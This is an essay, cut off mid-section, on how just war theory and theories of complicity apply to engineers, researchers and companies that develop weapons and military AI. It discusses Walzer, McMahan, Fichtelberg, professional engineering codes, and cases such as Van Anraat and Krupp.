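# Just war theory and the engineers and companies who develop military technology

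## The criteria of just war theory and the people who make weapons

Just war theory is a moral tradition that judges wars by two sets of conditions, one for starting a war (*jus ad bellum*) and one for fighting it (*jus in bello*). Most people connect the tradition with Christianity, though the philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) notes that every culture has had some form of it. Its best-known modern statement is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which Tony Coady recalls in the *Australian Book Review* (2010) became a standard text in Western military academies.

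Writers in the just war tradition addressed rulers, who decide on war, and soldiers, who fight it. Someone who designs a guidance system does neither, but Aaron Fichtelberg (2006) is among those who argue that the theory also binds weapon designers.

Realists and pacifists both reject just war theory. Realists, as philosophers of war use the word, deny that morality applies once war begins. Pacifists hold that no plausible moral theory could permit anything as terrible as war. Some pacifists concede that a war might be justified in principle, but argue that nobody can fight one in practice without deliberately killing people who have done nothing to lose their protection. Few philosophers are realists. In *War*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, Lazar treats pacifism as the real challenge and grants that there may be no justified wars, a doubt that Pope Francis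 shared about modern wars. If realism is true, only law, contract and interest bear on a weapons engineer's work, whereas if pacifism is true, the engineer should probably find another job. Just war theorists think that some wars are permissible, and so that somebody may have to make the weapons to fight them.

### The conditions for going to war

Just war theory usually lists six conditions for going to war. One of them, just cause, requires that the war be an attempt to avert a certain kind of injury, which traditional theorists limit to attacks on one's own state or an ally and atrocities grave enough to warrant armed rescue. The coalition that drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991 had a just cause, and Iraq, which was holding Kuwaiti land and oil, did not.

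Legitimate authority requires that whoever wages the war have the standing to do so, which usually means a state following its own proper procedures. Governments can meet this condition with rather weak authorization. Jeff McMahan's *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006) gives the example of the Johnson administration, which treated the Gulf of Tonkin resolution as authorization for war in Vietnam.

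Right intention requires that the state aim at the just cause and not use it as a pretext. India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971 stopped mass killing and broke up a rival state, and people still argue about which of the two the Indian government intended. Reasonable prospect of success rules out wars that will kill people without achieving their aim. Denmark's government surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940 because its army had no hope of defending the country.

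Last resort requires that no less harmful way of achieving the just cause be available. The word "last" can mislead, because some other option nearly always has some chance of working. Lazar compares the options by their harm and their likelihood of success. If diplomacy would do less harm than war and is at least as likely to succeed, war is not a last resort. If diplomacy would do less harm but is less likely to succeed, one has to ask whether the reduction in harm justifies the extra risk of failure. Lazar gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of a government applying the principle too eagerly.

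The sixth condition, proportionality, requires that the good a war achieves outweigh the harm it causes. Lazar cites an estimate that the same invasion caused half a million deaths, directly or indirectly, over eight years. A defender of the war has to name a good that outweighs those deaths.

Lazar thinks only two of the six criteria, proportionality and last resort, are strictly necessary, so a war can fail one of the other four and still be just. The others matter because they affect whether a war meets those two. A hopeless war, for instance, is normally disproportionate because its harms achieve nothing, but a people facing extermination might have poor odds and still have no better option than to fight.

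### The conditions for fighting

Just war theory sets three conditions on conduct in war. One of them, discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. It is not always obvious how to apply it. In 2026 Iran struck data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates owned by the American company Amazon Web Services. The centres provided a wide range of civilian services, as Laura Bruun and Marta Bo observe in *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a briefing from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Such a building is a permissible target only if it is also used enough for military purposes to count as a military object.

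Proportionality in this second setting requires that the harm an attack does to civilians as a side effect not be excessive for the military advantage. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied bombers attacked French railways to slow German reinforcements, and their commanders knew that French people living beside the rail yards would die. The in bello question is how many deaths the delay was worth. Necessity requires the least harmful means that will achieve the military aim. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the heavy-water plant at Vemork in February 1943 without killing anyone. After the Germans repaired it, American bombers attacked the plant and killed about twenty civilians. The raid satisfied necessity only if a second party of saboteurs could not have got in.

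Necessity and proportionality are easy to confuse. Suppose someone is about to kill you. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, but if you could stop the attack by knocking them out, killing them would be unnecessary and therefore wrong.

The two kinds of proportionality also weigh different things and consider different alternatives. Ad bellum proportionality weighs all the morally relevant good and harm of a war, including its aftermath, and compares fighting with not fighting at all. In bello proportionality weighs the military advantage of a single attack against the harm to bystanders, and compares making the attack with not making it. A war can therefore be proportionate even if a particular air raid in it is not. Some reasons count in only one of the two assessments. For example, a soldier's oath is a reason to carry out an operation once a war has begun, but letting soldiers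 keep their oaths is not a reason to start one.

People make all these judgments before they know the results, so they have to weigh expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. An attack with a one in ten chance of killing fifty bystanders, and no other risk to them, has an expected harm of five deaths. The probabilities are often guesswork for a commander, and much more so for someone designing a weapon that may be in service for decades.

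### Do soldiers answer for the cause?

Walzer treats the two sets of conditions separately. In his view, a soldier who obeys the in bello rules does no wrong by fighting, even in a war of aggression, because the leaders who ordered the war are to blame for the aggression. This is the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight, whichever side has the just cause. Fotion (2009), in a review of *Killing in War*, gives the example of Rommel's and Montgomery's men, who on this view could shoot at each other in North Africa as moral equals. Fotion admits that the doctrine sounds bizarre when put that way.

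The argument for the moral equality of combatants is that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked and loses it by becoming a danger to others. Soldiers on both sides endanger each other, so each may attack the other, but neither may attack civilians, who threaten nobody. Walzer also considers blame. In a passage reprinted in the Open University's *The moral equality of combatants*, a soldier looks across at the enemy and sees "poor sods, just like me", caught in a war they did not make. Where soldiers do not fight freely, Walzer bases their equal standing on "a shared servitude".

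McMahan denies the second step of the argument, in articles going back to 1994 and then at length in *Killing in War* (2009). People do not normally lose their rights by being dangerous. If a malicious stranger attacks you and you fight back, you become dangerous to the stranger but lose no rights. *A challenge to the reigning theory of the just war* (Barry 2011) retells a second case from the book, in which a police officer shoots at a murderer in the middle of a killing spree. If the murderer kills the officer in self-defence, he commits another murder. McMahan argues that the same reasoning applies in war. Soldiers who defend their country against an invasion have not forfeited their rights, so the invaders who kill them kill innocent people, however carefully they spare civilians. Soldiers on the unjust side therefore cannot really satisfy discrimination. They generally cannot satisfy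 proportionality either, because progress toward an unjust end cannot offset anyone's death. This position, known as revisionist just war theory, holds that ordinary individual morality governs killing in war and that those who fight for an unjust cause do wrong.

Defenders of equality argue that soldiers consent to the risk, as boxers do. McMahan answers that people forced to take up arms by an invasion have not consented, and that coercion may excuse a killing but cannot give anyone a right to kill. An argument from institutions is harder to dismiss. It holds that an army protecting a decent society needs soldiers who obey, just as a prison needs jailers who do not release convicts they believe innocent. McMahan answers that the jailer defers to a court, which has procedures designed to find the truth, and that no comparable procedure stands behind a decision to go to war. Defenders of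 equality also argue that soldiers may not know their cause is unjust. McMahan thinks soldiers' belief in their cause is seldom reasonable, given how often governments have lied about war and how few wars have had a just cause.

Revisionism has its own problem, which Lazar calls the responsibility dilemma. People are liable to attack if they have done something that removes their moral protection against harm. If a small contribution to an unjust war is enough to make someone liable, then so are a great many taxpayers, voters and factory workers. If only a large contribution is enough, many ineffective or frightened soldiers are not liable, and hardly any real war could be fought justly. McMahan replies that civilians are generally much less responsible than soldiers, but Lazar doubts this. McMahan does not propose to change the law. Coady reports in the Australian Book Review that McMahan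 would, for practical reasons, keep equal legal status for soldiers on both sides and an absolute legal ban on deliberately attacking civilians.

The dispute determines how much weapons makers have to judge for themselves. If Walzer is right about soldiers, and if the same reasoning applies to engineers, then an engineer may leave the justice of the war to the government and consider only whether soldiers can use the weapon within the rules. The second assumption is doubtful, because Walzer's case rests partly on soldiers' servitude, and an engineer on a civilian contract can resign. If McMahan is right, helping an unjust cause is wrong for anyone morally responsible for doing so, whether soldier or civilian, and the engineer has to ask what the weapon is for. Some civilians may even bear more responsibility than the infantry. McMahan's own example, in Barry's account, is the United Fruit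 Company executives who helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. Coady thinks McMahan assigns responsibility too widely among ordinary citizens, but still finds the charge persuasive against scientists who devise new weapons for an unjust war.

### Who makes weapons, and what they have to decide

A weapons maker is anyone who researches, designs or produces weapons or the systems that support them. This definition covers many people, with very different amounts of control. A university researcher may hold a military grant for work on materials or navigation before any product is planned. An engineer at an arms company turns a specification into a working design. Managers choose which contracts to bid for, the firm signs them, and investors, who make nothing themselves, provide the money. Lazar cites figures according to which up to a quarter of the population of a modern industrial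 country works in war-related industries.

Suppliers of dual-use software, which has both civilian and military uses, have recently become much more prominent. *When algorithms go to war*, a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the British campaign group Privacy International, documents how some of the world's largest technology companies, including makers of chips and networks such as Nvidia and Cisco, have become key suppliers to armed forces. Many of the firms now selling military AI are new to the trade. Bruun and Bo point out that these firms are dealing with international humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict, for the first time.

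The people who make weapons are in a different position from soldiers. Fichtelberg lists the obvious differences: engineers work far from the battlefield in place and time, hold no rank, answer to a supervisor and ultimately to stockholders, and have no say in when the armed forces use a weapon or against whom. The difference in time is probably the most awkward for just war theory. A soldier ordered to deploy can ask whether the war has a just cause, but the engineers who designed the B-52 bomber, which first flew in 1952, could not ask that about Vietnam in 1965, Iraq in 1991 or Afghanistan in 2001. When people develop a weapon, there is often no war yet for the ad bellum conditions to apply to, only a range of possible wars and possible owners of the weapon. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) suggests a question that suits weapon makers better: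 whether their present work is likely to push the world into a more violent future.

Acting early can also mean having more influence. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that companies make the design choices behind military AI long before anyone deploys it. *Collaboration without over reliance* (2026), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, singles out one such choice, the decision threshold, which is the point at which a system classifies something as a target. A low threshold makes the system flag more noncombatants. The engineer who sets it affects discrimination in every later attack that relies on the system, and so has more influence over it than most riflemen. But that engineer may know very little about fighting. In Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), Arnaud Valli of the military AI company Comand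 AI warned that developers of dual-use technology could lose touch with battlefield conditions, where their programming may lead to deaths.

"Earlier and further away" is only partly true of software. A shell manufacturer's part ends when the shell leaves the factory, but AI products often need monitoring, updates and refinement while armed forces are using them. According to SIPRI's briefing, an army without the expertise to manage a system may rely on the supplier's advice during operations. Such a supplier knows which war it is helping with and can usually withdraw.

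Weapons makers might want guidance from just war theory on three choices: whether to do such work at all, which employers to join and governments to supply, and which weapons to work on. The ad bellum conditions usually apply to the second choice, because a customer's past and likely future wars are the best evidence of what the weapons will be used for. The in bello conditions apply to the third, because some weapons are much harder than others to aim only at combatants. Not everyone has all three choices to the same degree. A junior engineer can refuse a project or leave but cannot choose the firm's customers, while an investor can sell the shares but will rarely know what the firm is developing.

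## Why the rules of war might bind civilian engineers

Fichtelberg, who worked in criminal justice at the University of Delaware, set out his case for holding weapons engineers to just war theory in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*. He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The rules of war apply to people because of what they do, whatever their uniform or rank.
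2. Engineers are as essential to modern war as soldiers are.
3. Duties to an employer give way to weightier moral duties, and the rules of war are weightier.
4. So the rules of war bind engineers, in a form adapted to their work.

### Rank and distance

Fichtelberg uses the first premise to answer the objection that engineers are civilians outside the chain of command. He gives the example of a civilian who picks up a rifle and attacks enemy troops. Even though the civilian has no uniform or training, the troops may shoot back, and the civilian has a duty to spare bystanders. States also punish such people as unlawful combatants, which would be strange if the rules applied only to soldiers. Army medics and chaplains support his premise too, because they wear uniforms but the law does not count them as combatants.

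But the civilian with the rifle is fighting and the engineer is not, so Fichtelberg needs the second premise to extend the argument from one to the other. That premise is too broad as it stands. Farmers and power-station workers are also essential to a war, and hardly anyone thinks a wheat farmer has to worry about the army's choice of targets. Fichtelberg offers a better premise elsewhere in the article: arms makers produce goods designed, directly or indirectly, to inflict harm. If the second premise is that engineers design the means of fighting, the argument applies to someone who designs artillery fuses but not to someone who grows wheat. It is still unclear whether it applies to someone who designs a chip used in both missiles and washing machines.

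Fichtelberg also raises the objection that engineers work far from the battlefield, sometimes decades before the battle, but his reply deals only with rank. The points about distance and delay can be answered too. Drone crews in Nevada have killed people in Afghanistan, and the rules of war bound them as much as they bind any infantryman. A soldier who lays a mine may kill someone twenty years later, and the delay does not excuse him. Distance matters only because an engineer far from the battle usually cannot foresee the target, and somebody else usually decides whether to fire. Fichtelberg accepts that this makes a difference, and holds that an engineer who designs "a perfectly normal weapon of war" is not responsible if others turn it on civilians. For harder cases, he borrows from the criminal law on accessories and speaks of "second order responsibility".

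Civilian engineers can also refuse more easily because they are outside the chain of command. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, once considered the case of an engineer whom the Army Reserve was mobilizing to do design work. The board decided that the society's code still applied to the engineer in uniform, but that a serving officer generally could not resign or report a problem outside the military. A civilian doing the same work could do both. Civilian engineers are supposed to be free from the rules of war because they hold no rank, but for the same reason they lack one of the better excuses for breaking them.

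### Loyalty to an employer

One objection to holding engineers to the rules of war is that they owe their employers good work and their clients the best product they can make. As Fichtelberg states the objection, a designer who fell short of this because they felt a duty to build moral weapons would be "an irresponsible employee, not a just warrior". Doctors and lawyers also have duties to their clients, and nobody expects them to follow military ethics too.

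The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks. A lawyer may defend a guilty client because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge decides between them, but a government's order for missiles has no such opponent or judge. Fichtelberg himself replies that many people admire whistleblowers who break faith with a firm to expose serious wrongdoing, so loyalty to an employer must give way when it conflicts with a weightier duty. That loyalty also exists only because two parties agreed to it, while the principles governing the use of force do not depend on any such agreement. Lazar similarly calls the "ought" in "how ought we to fight?" unqualified, meaning that the question is not about law or an army's rules of engagement.

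However, whistleblowing shows only that engineers *may* put other duties ahead of loyalty, and Fichtelberg's argument requires that they *must*. NSPE's board relied on this distinction in an older case. An engineer at a firm with large defence contracts kept complaining that a subcontractor's work was late and too expensive, and his managers put him on probation. The board found that he had an ethical right to take the matter further but no duty to, because the code requires engineers to withdraw and report only when the work endangers public health, safety or welfare.

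He comes closer to showing that the rules must bind engineers when he compares them with soldiers who plead that they were following orders. Military courts and international tribunals have rejected that defence since Nuremberg. If an order does not excuse a soldier, who may face a court-martial for refusing, a manager's instruction hardly excuses an engineer, who may lose a job. That seems right, but the comparison helps only once we know that the work is wrong. An engineer who designs shells for a country under invasion may be doing nothing that needs a defence.

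Some engineers would say they are serving their country and not just a firm. Fichtelberg grants that American arms makers have contributed a great deal to the nation's security, but he thinks patriotism comes second to profit in an industry that sells all over the world. He cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft and the Crusader howitzer, which lobbyists fought to keep although many experts thought the country no longer needed them. His argument is stronger against firms than against the people in them, because an engineer can have good reasons for building something even when the company's reasons for selling it are bad.

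Fichtelberg's conclusion is correspondingly modest, and it gives engineers little guidance on how to judge their own work. He says that engineers are not responsible in the same way as soldiers. They can also refuse in different ways, by blowing the whistle, resigning or, in extreme cases, practising civil disobedience at work. He offers no decision procedure for choosing an employer, because the answer depends on the firm's culture and on the politics of the states it sells to. He also leaves open whether engineers have a duty to find out how their weapons are used. This omission matters because many engineers work on one small part of a large project, and a subcontractor may have no idea what the whole project is for.

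### What the professional codes require

When Fichtelberg looked at the engineering profession's codes of ethics in 2006, he found general promises to protect the public but nothing about the problems peculiar to weapons work. The arms companies' own codes did not address those problems either. Lockheed Martin's, for example, dealt only with business practices.

Twenty years later the engineering societies have changed little. NSPE's code, last revised in July 2019, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to act as faithful agents of their employers. It also forbids them to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts, which supports Fichtelberg's third premise. Neither this code nor that of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) mentions weapons. IEEE members used to accept responsibility for making decisions consistent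 with public safety, and they now promise to hold public safety paramount. They also promise to avoid injuring others "by false or malicious actions, rumors" or abuse, which sounds more like a rule about treating colleagues than about building weapons. The institute's standards arm still held participants to the code's core principles in January 2026, according to IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior* (2026).

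Neither code defines "the public", which makes both hard to apply to weapons. A reliable bomb may well protect the public if the term means the engineer's own country, but if it includes the people being bombed, building most weapons violates the codes.

NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, an opinion from its ethics board, comes closest to the subject. In this invented case, Engineer Z is designing equipment for loading shells, bombs and missiles. The equipment protects the people who handle the munitions and also gets the munitions into combat faster. Engineer Z has doubts about the second purpose and asks to move to other work once the project is finished. The board considers whether someone who knows about both purposes may ethically take part. It concludes that protecting the handlers is ethical and that declining the lethal part would be ethical too. It does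 not rule on whether doing the lethal part is ethical, and says in a footnote that it is not deciding on the ethics of war. It mentions just war theory as the position between nationalism and pacifism, then leaves the matter to the engineer's conscience.

The board also suggested that Engineer Z might save more lives by staying on the project. It drew on an earlier case about a junior engineer who refused to design a wasteful lawn irrigation system for a resort in a dry region, but could have proposed a better one instead. The comparison is weak because a more efficient loader puts more bombs on aircraft, while a more efficient sprinkler reduces the waste of water.

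The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, goes further. Under the code that ACM (2018) adopted, people who build a system that is meant to cause harm must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and minimize all harm, intended or not. The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* that they added the rule on intended harm after some members complained that a plain duty to avoid harm was inconsistent with military and police work. They also specified that "the public" means everyone affected, a question the engineering codes leave open. ACM's is the only one of the three codes with a rule written with weapons work in mind, and ACM (2017) explained in a footnote to the annotated draft that it chose the new wording to show that members may take defence jobs without breaking the code.

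The ACM code does not explain what would justify the harm. In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, Becker (2018) imagines a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. The draft code told developers to minimize only *unintended* harm, so it favoured the hydrogen bomb, whose harm is intended. ACM corrected this in the final text. Becker also wanted a test of proportionality and, in many cases, wanted somebody other than the developers to approve the justification, as an ethics board does for experiments on people. The final text includes neither. Just war theory also has a test of proportionality, and its requirement of legitimate authority loosely resembles outside approval.

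### Does just war theory add anything?

Someone might accept all this and still see no use for just war theory, because ordinary morality already forbids helping people commit serious wrongs. An engineer who knowingly helps an army massacre civilians breaks that rule, and can see this without a list of criteria. If every engineer who does wrong by the standards of just war theory has also helped with a serious wrong in the ordinary sense, the theory is redundant. Some of Fichtelberg's own comparisons support this objection. For example, he likens certain engineers to a dealer who sells weapons to a street gang, and people judge such a dealer without using just war theory.

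Fichtelberg thinks that the wrongs in question "can only be adequately grasped by referring to the canons of military ethics". In one of his examples, an imaginary researcher designs camouflage that lets soldiers pass as children or old people. Camouflage hurts nobody by itself, and soldiers are normally allowed to hide, but troops who have been ambushed by soldiers disguised as children may start shooting at real children. The example is good, but "only" is too strong, because the design is also wrong under the ordinary rule against endangering children. Fichtelberg also holds that Kantians, utilitarians and Aristotelians all arrive at the central principles of just war theory from their own starting points, which would be odd if ordinary moral reasoning could not reach those principles.

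A weaker version of his reply succeeds. People cannot follow the rule against helping with wrongs unless they know which acts are wrong, and this is much harder to tell in war. Blowing up a bridge with people on it is murder in peacetime, but in wartime it may be permissible, depending on who is crossing, what the army uses the bridge for and how many bystanders will die. Engineers who design the bomb need a standard for judging such attacks to tell whether they are helping with a wrong, and the principles of discrimination and proportionality provide one.

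ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons illustrates what happens without such a standard. A fictional contractor agrees to put lethal weapons on its autonomous vehicles, and several engineers resign and plan to speak out. ACM concludes that they would be right to speak out, even in breach of their confidentiality agreements, though they must accept the legal consequences. It reasons partly that the company's systems could suppress free speech, invade bystanders' privacy and expose innocent people to pain or death "without due process". These are excellent reasons not to arm a police drone. In war, however, soldiers fire without first holding a hearing, and proportionality permits some attacks that will kill innocent bystanders. A strict demand for due process would rule out nearly every weapon, including those a country uses to stop an invasion.

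A defender of the redundancy objection can reply that engineers just need to think harder in ordinary moral terms. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a defence of the weapons industry, argues roughly this when it says that the industry's codes and laws sometimes need to be supplemented by more general moral reflection. McMahan and other revisionists could agree, since they regard just war theory as ordinary morality worked out for war. On their view the objection is correct but gives little reason to give up the theory. Medical ethics is arguably ordinary morality too, and doctors still find it useful to have it worked out in advance. *Engineering the just war* (2006), a paper on teaching engineering ethics, points out that people have discussed the ethics of warfare for millennia, so engineers do not have to start from nothing.

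On Walzer's view, the theory is not redundant, because it permits soldiers in an unjust war to kill when ordinary morality would not. But this means engineers face two standards instead of one. Suppose an engineer in an aggressor state designs a missile so accurate that it hits only soldiers. If Walzer is right, the troops who fire it do no wrong, and the engineer has at most helped the leaders with their aggression. If McMahan is right, the missile kills innocent people every time it hits its target, and the engineer has helped to kill them.

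Just war theory also leaves a gap that ordinary morality has to fill. Its criteria cover who may start a war and whom soldiers may attack, but not how much someone has to contribute to a wrongful attack before sharing the blame for it. That is a question of complicity, or responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. So it is probably more accurate to say that engineers have a duty not to help others break the rules of war than that the rules bind them directly. The two usually amount to the same thing, except when a weapon is never used. For example, a chemist might develop a nerve gas that sits in a bunker until the government destroys it. Developing the gas was wrong from the start if the rules bind the chemist directly, but if the duty is only not to help with wrongdoing, the objection has to be that the chemist risked contributing to a wrongful attack, since none took place.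 Fichtelberg allows that the designer of such a weapon is "perhaps" not to blame if it stays unused, but then calls the designing itself a breach of the ethics of warfare. The objection about risk seems better, because it also explains why it would be worse to develop the gas for a government that was likely to use it.

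## Responsibility for what others do with a weapon

Suppose an air force fires a missile into a crowded market that its commanders know contains no soldiers, and kills thirty people. The general who ordered the attack and the pilot who carried it out are murderers. Other people also had a part in the deaths. An engineer at an arms company designed the missile's fuse. A programmer wrote a free image-recognition library for sorting wildlife photographs, and the arms company built it into the missile's guidance system. A mathematician on a defence ministry grant proved a theorem about comparing images, which the programmer used to make the library faster. None of the three chose the target or knew about the attack.

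Fichtelberg intends his "second order responsibility" for people in this position, and he models it on three ideas from criminal law. An accessory gives a criminal material support, a conspirator joins a common plan, and under the civil-law doctrine of *culpa in causa* people answer for knowingly taking part in events that lead to a crime. Weapons makers most resemble accessories. The fuse engineer supported the air force but never agreed to a plan to bomb markets. Conspiracy also mattered less at Nuremberg than Fichtelberg suggests. The tribunal sentenced nobody to death without convicting him of war crimes or crimes against humanity, though Fichtelberg writes that some Nazis were executed solely for belonging to a conspiracy. Rudolf Hess, whom it convicted only of conspiracy and aggressive war, got life imprisonment.

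Fichtelberg rejects strict liability, under which manufacturers answer for the harm their products do even if they were not careless, because it makes little sense for products that are supposed to do harm. He does not want to excuse engineers altogether either, but he says little about what a position in between would look like. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer more guidance. They make the blame for complicity depend on how bad the main wrong is, how far the helper was morally responsible for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The attack on the market is equally bad whichever of the three helpers we consider, so any difference in blame between them has to come from the other three factors.

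### Contributing through someone else's act

To be complicit in a wrong, a person must have causally contributed to it, or at least done something that might have made a difference. Someone who cheers at the news of the bombing behaves horribly but is not complicit in it. The engineer, the programmer and the mathematician all contributed, though the programmer did so only through the arms company, and the mathematician only through the programmer.

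They might all reply that the general's decision breaks the connection between them and the harm, because when a sane adult freely chooses to do harm with something, only that person is responsible. Fichtelberg answers with a passage from *Causation in Law*, in which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré point out that people are also blamed for neglecting common precautions when someone else deliberately exploits the neglect. If a gun owner leaves a loaded pistol on a park bench and a stranger shoots someone with it, the owner shares the blame. If people can share the blame for a stranger's free choice because they were careless, they can also share it when they knowingly hand over the pistol.

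A general who orders an attack is fully responsible for that order, however many people made it possible, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. But since the general chose freely, the others answer for helping with a killing, which is normally less serious than killing. The philosopher John Forge, who opposes weapons research in general, would be less forgiving, because he thinks providing the means to harm already needs a justification. Autonomous weapons complicate matters further, since a person may not have chosen the particular target.

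### Knowledge

Under Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard for complicity, helpers are complicit if they knew, or could and should have known, that they might be contributing to a wrong, even if they did not want it to happen. Taken literally, this standard is too low, because anyone who makes kitchen knives knows that some buyer might stab someone. It should also require some minimum likelihood that the wrong will occur. The fuse engineer knows that the product will kill people but may have good reason to think that this air force attacks only military targets. The engineer no longer has that reason if the same air force bombed two markets last year.

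Fichtelberg's test for dual-use equipment is whether the designers know that its use is "specifically or primarily" not peaceful. The word "primarily" makes the test too lenient. Suppose a pesticide company learns that a customer uses a tenth of each delivery to murder prisoners. The company has to stop selling to that customer, even though the rest is used to kill lice.

The programmer at first had no idea that anyone would put the library in a missile. Suppose the arms company then writes to report that the software confuses trucks with market stalls seen from above. The programmer now knows about the military use and can decide whether to fix the fault. Fixing it might spare some civilians if the air force is trying to hit trucks, but a programmer who knows that the air force is not trying to hit trucks cannot use that as an excuse. Withdrawing the library would achieve little by then,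 because the company already has a copy, but the programmer can refuse to do any more work on it.

The mathematician might say that basic research has no particular use, so there was nothing to know. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that American military funding makes this claim hard to maintain. They examined 7,187 documents in which the US Department of Defense invited grant applications between 2007 and 2023. One fellowship was for "blue sky" research with no specific application, but the research had to relate to long-term national security needs. Its suggested topics included work on neural activity that might help connect soldiers to AI agents. An army call for research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, included helping to aim artillery as a suggested use. Widder and colleagues call this process enlistment, and think the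 label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room". The label "non-weapons" can do the same. At Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the department, it covered an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher, because the university itself had not put any weapons on it.

Widder and colleagues examined what the department hoped to get from its grants but did not trace what it got. Still, a mathematician who wrote an application to suit such a call can hardly claim to be surprised by a military use. But knowing that a ministry wants better weapons is very different from knowing that it will bomb a market. The theorem would also have helped the air force just as much if the mathematician had proved it on a civilian grant and published it in the same journal. The military grant makes a causal difference only if the ministry's interests influenced which problem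 the mathematician chose or the work would not have happened without the money.

### Purpose

Lepora and Goodin disagree with the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz about whether an accomplice has to intend anything in common with the wrongdoer. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) begins with people connected to harms they did not individually set out to cause, such as someone who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). His main example is the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned without any one of them, but each took part in burning it, and Kutz thinks there would be something wrong with an airman who felt no regret because he personally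 made no difference.

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz confuses participating with contributing. People participate by joining others and doing their part, but they can contribute to a wrong without joining anything. The programmer contributed to the attack on the market but did not participate in it. The fuse engineer is harder to classify. The engineer was part of the joint project if it was arming the air force, but not if it was bombing the market. The verdict under Kutz's principle therefore depends on how we describe what the group was doing, which is awkward for a principle meant to settle who is accountable.

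Lepora and Goodin seem right that knowledge without a shared purpose can be enough for complicity. Otherwise an arms dealer who cares only about money could become less complicit by taking less interest in his customers' wars. Purpose still affects how much blame someone deserves. A fuse engineer who hopes the air force will bomb markets deserves more blame than one who dislikes the idea and keeps quiet, even if their fuses are identical.

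### How essential the contribution was

Some contributions matter more than others. A person who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin is essential to the murder, in an example that *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* uses. Most contributions to a war are less clear-cut, so Lepora and Goodin define a measure they call centrality. They consider all the ways in which the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask in what share of them the contribution is necessary:

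centrality = total probability of the ways that need the contribution ÷ total probability of all the ways

Suppose the air force was determined to attack the market and could have used the missile with this fuse (probability 50%), the same missile with a rival firm's fuse (20%), unguided bombs (20%) or artillery (10%). The fuse was necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.5. The image-recognition library was necessary in both cases that involve the missile, so its centrality is 0.7. If the theorem only made the library run faster, and the missile would have hit the market anyway, the theorem's centrality is zero.

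On these figures, the programmer's work was more central than the engineer's. Yet the engineer seems more to blame, because a missile fuse has no civilian use and the engineer knew who was buying it. Blame depends on more than centrality. In practice the probabilities would also be guesses, and the result depends on whether we count the fuse or the engineer's work on it as the contribution. The fuse may be necessary to an attack even though the company could have given the job to another engineer.

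### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who work on weapons often point out that someone else would do the job if they refused. Written out as an argument, it looks like this:

1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it just as well.
2. So my refusing will not prevent any harm.
3. Taking part in something is not wrong if refusing would not have prevented any harm.
4. So it is not wrong for me to take part.

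The first two steps are claims about what would happen, and they are sometimes true. A large arms company can replace a junior programmer within weeks. But replacing one of the few people who understand a particular sensor may take a year, and a war can end in that time. Refusals can also add up. Between 1984 and 1988 the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas, and supplied it to Iraq. According to the appeal judgment reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), Iraq's other suppliers had stopped by some time in 1984, and from 1985 it depended entirely on him for its supply. The first supplier to stop could have said correctly that others would carry on, but by 1985 van Anraat could not, because the others had stopped.

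Sometimes an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon would be replaced by someone worse. A careful engineer might design a fuse that disarms itself if it fails to go off, where a careless one would leave live explosives for children to find. That can be a good reason to stay, but an engineer who gives it cannot consistently also claim that refusing would change nothing.

The third step, which infers innocence from making no difference, is false. A hired killer is no less a murderer because the client could have hired someone else. Kutz's Dresden example shows that the same is true of groups. If the third step were true, hundreds of crews could burn a city without any of them doing wrong, as long as there were enough spare crews at the airfield. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, could accept this and blame only the commanders, though the same reasoning would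 excuse the commanders, who were also replaceable.

Being replaceable affects how much an engineer should give up to refuse the work. If resigning would stop an attack on a market, losing a salary would be a small sacrifice. If resigning would save nobody and the engineer has a family to support, there is less reason to resign. There is still some reason, because staying would mean helping to kill people in the market and sharing the blame.

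### What the courts required of suppliers

Courts have tried several arms makers and suppliers for what their customers did. Fichtelberg cites Gustav Krupp, the German steel and arms manufacturer, whom the Allies indicted in 1945 alongside Göring and other Nazi leaders for planning aggressive war. Fichtelberg concludes that Krupp "was considered to be a military aggressor" although he was neither a soldier nor a member of the government. The prosecutors did consider him one, but he was too senile to stand trial, and no court ruled on the charge.

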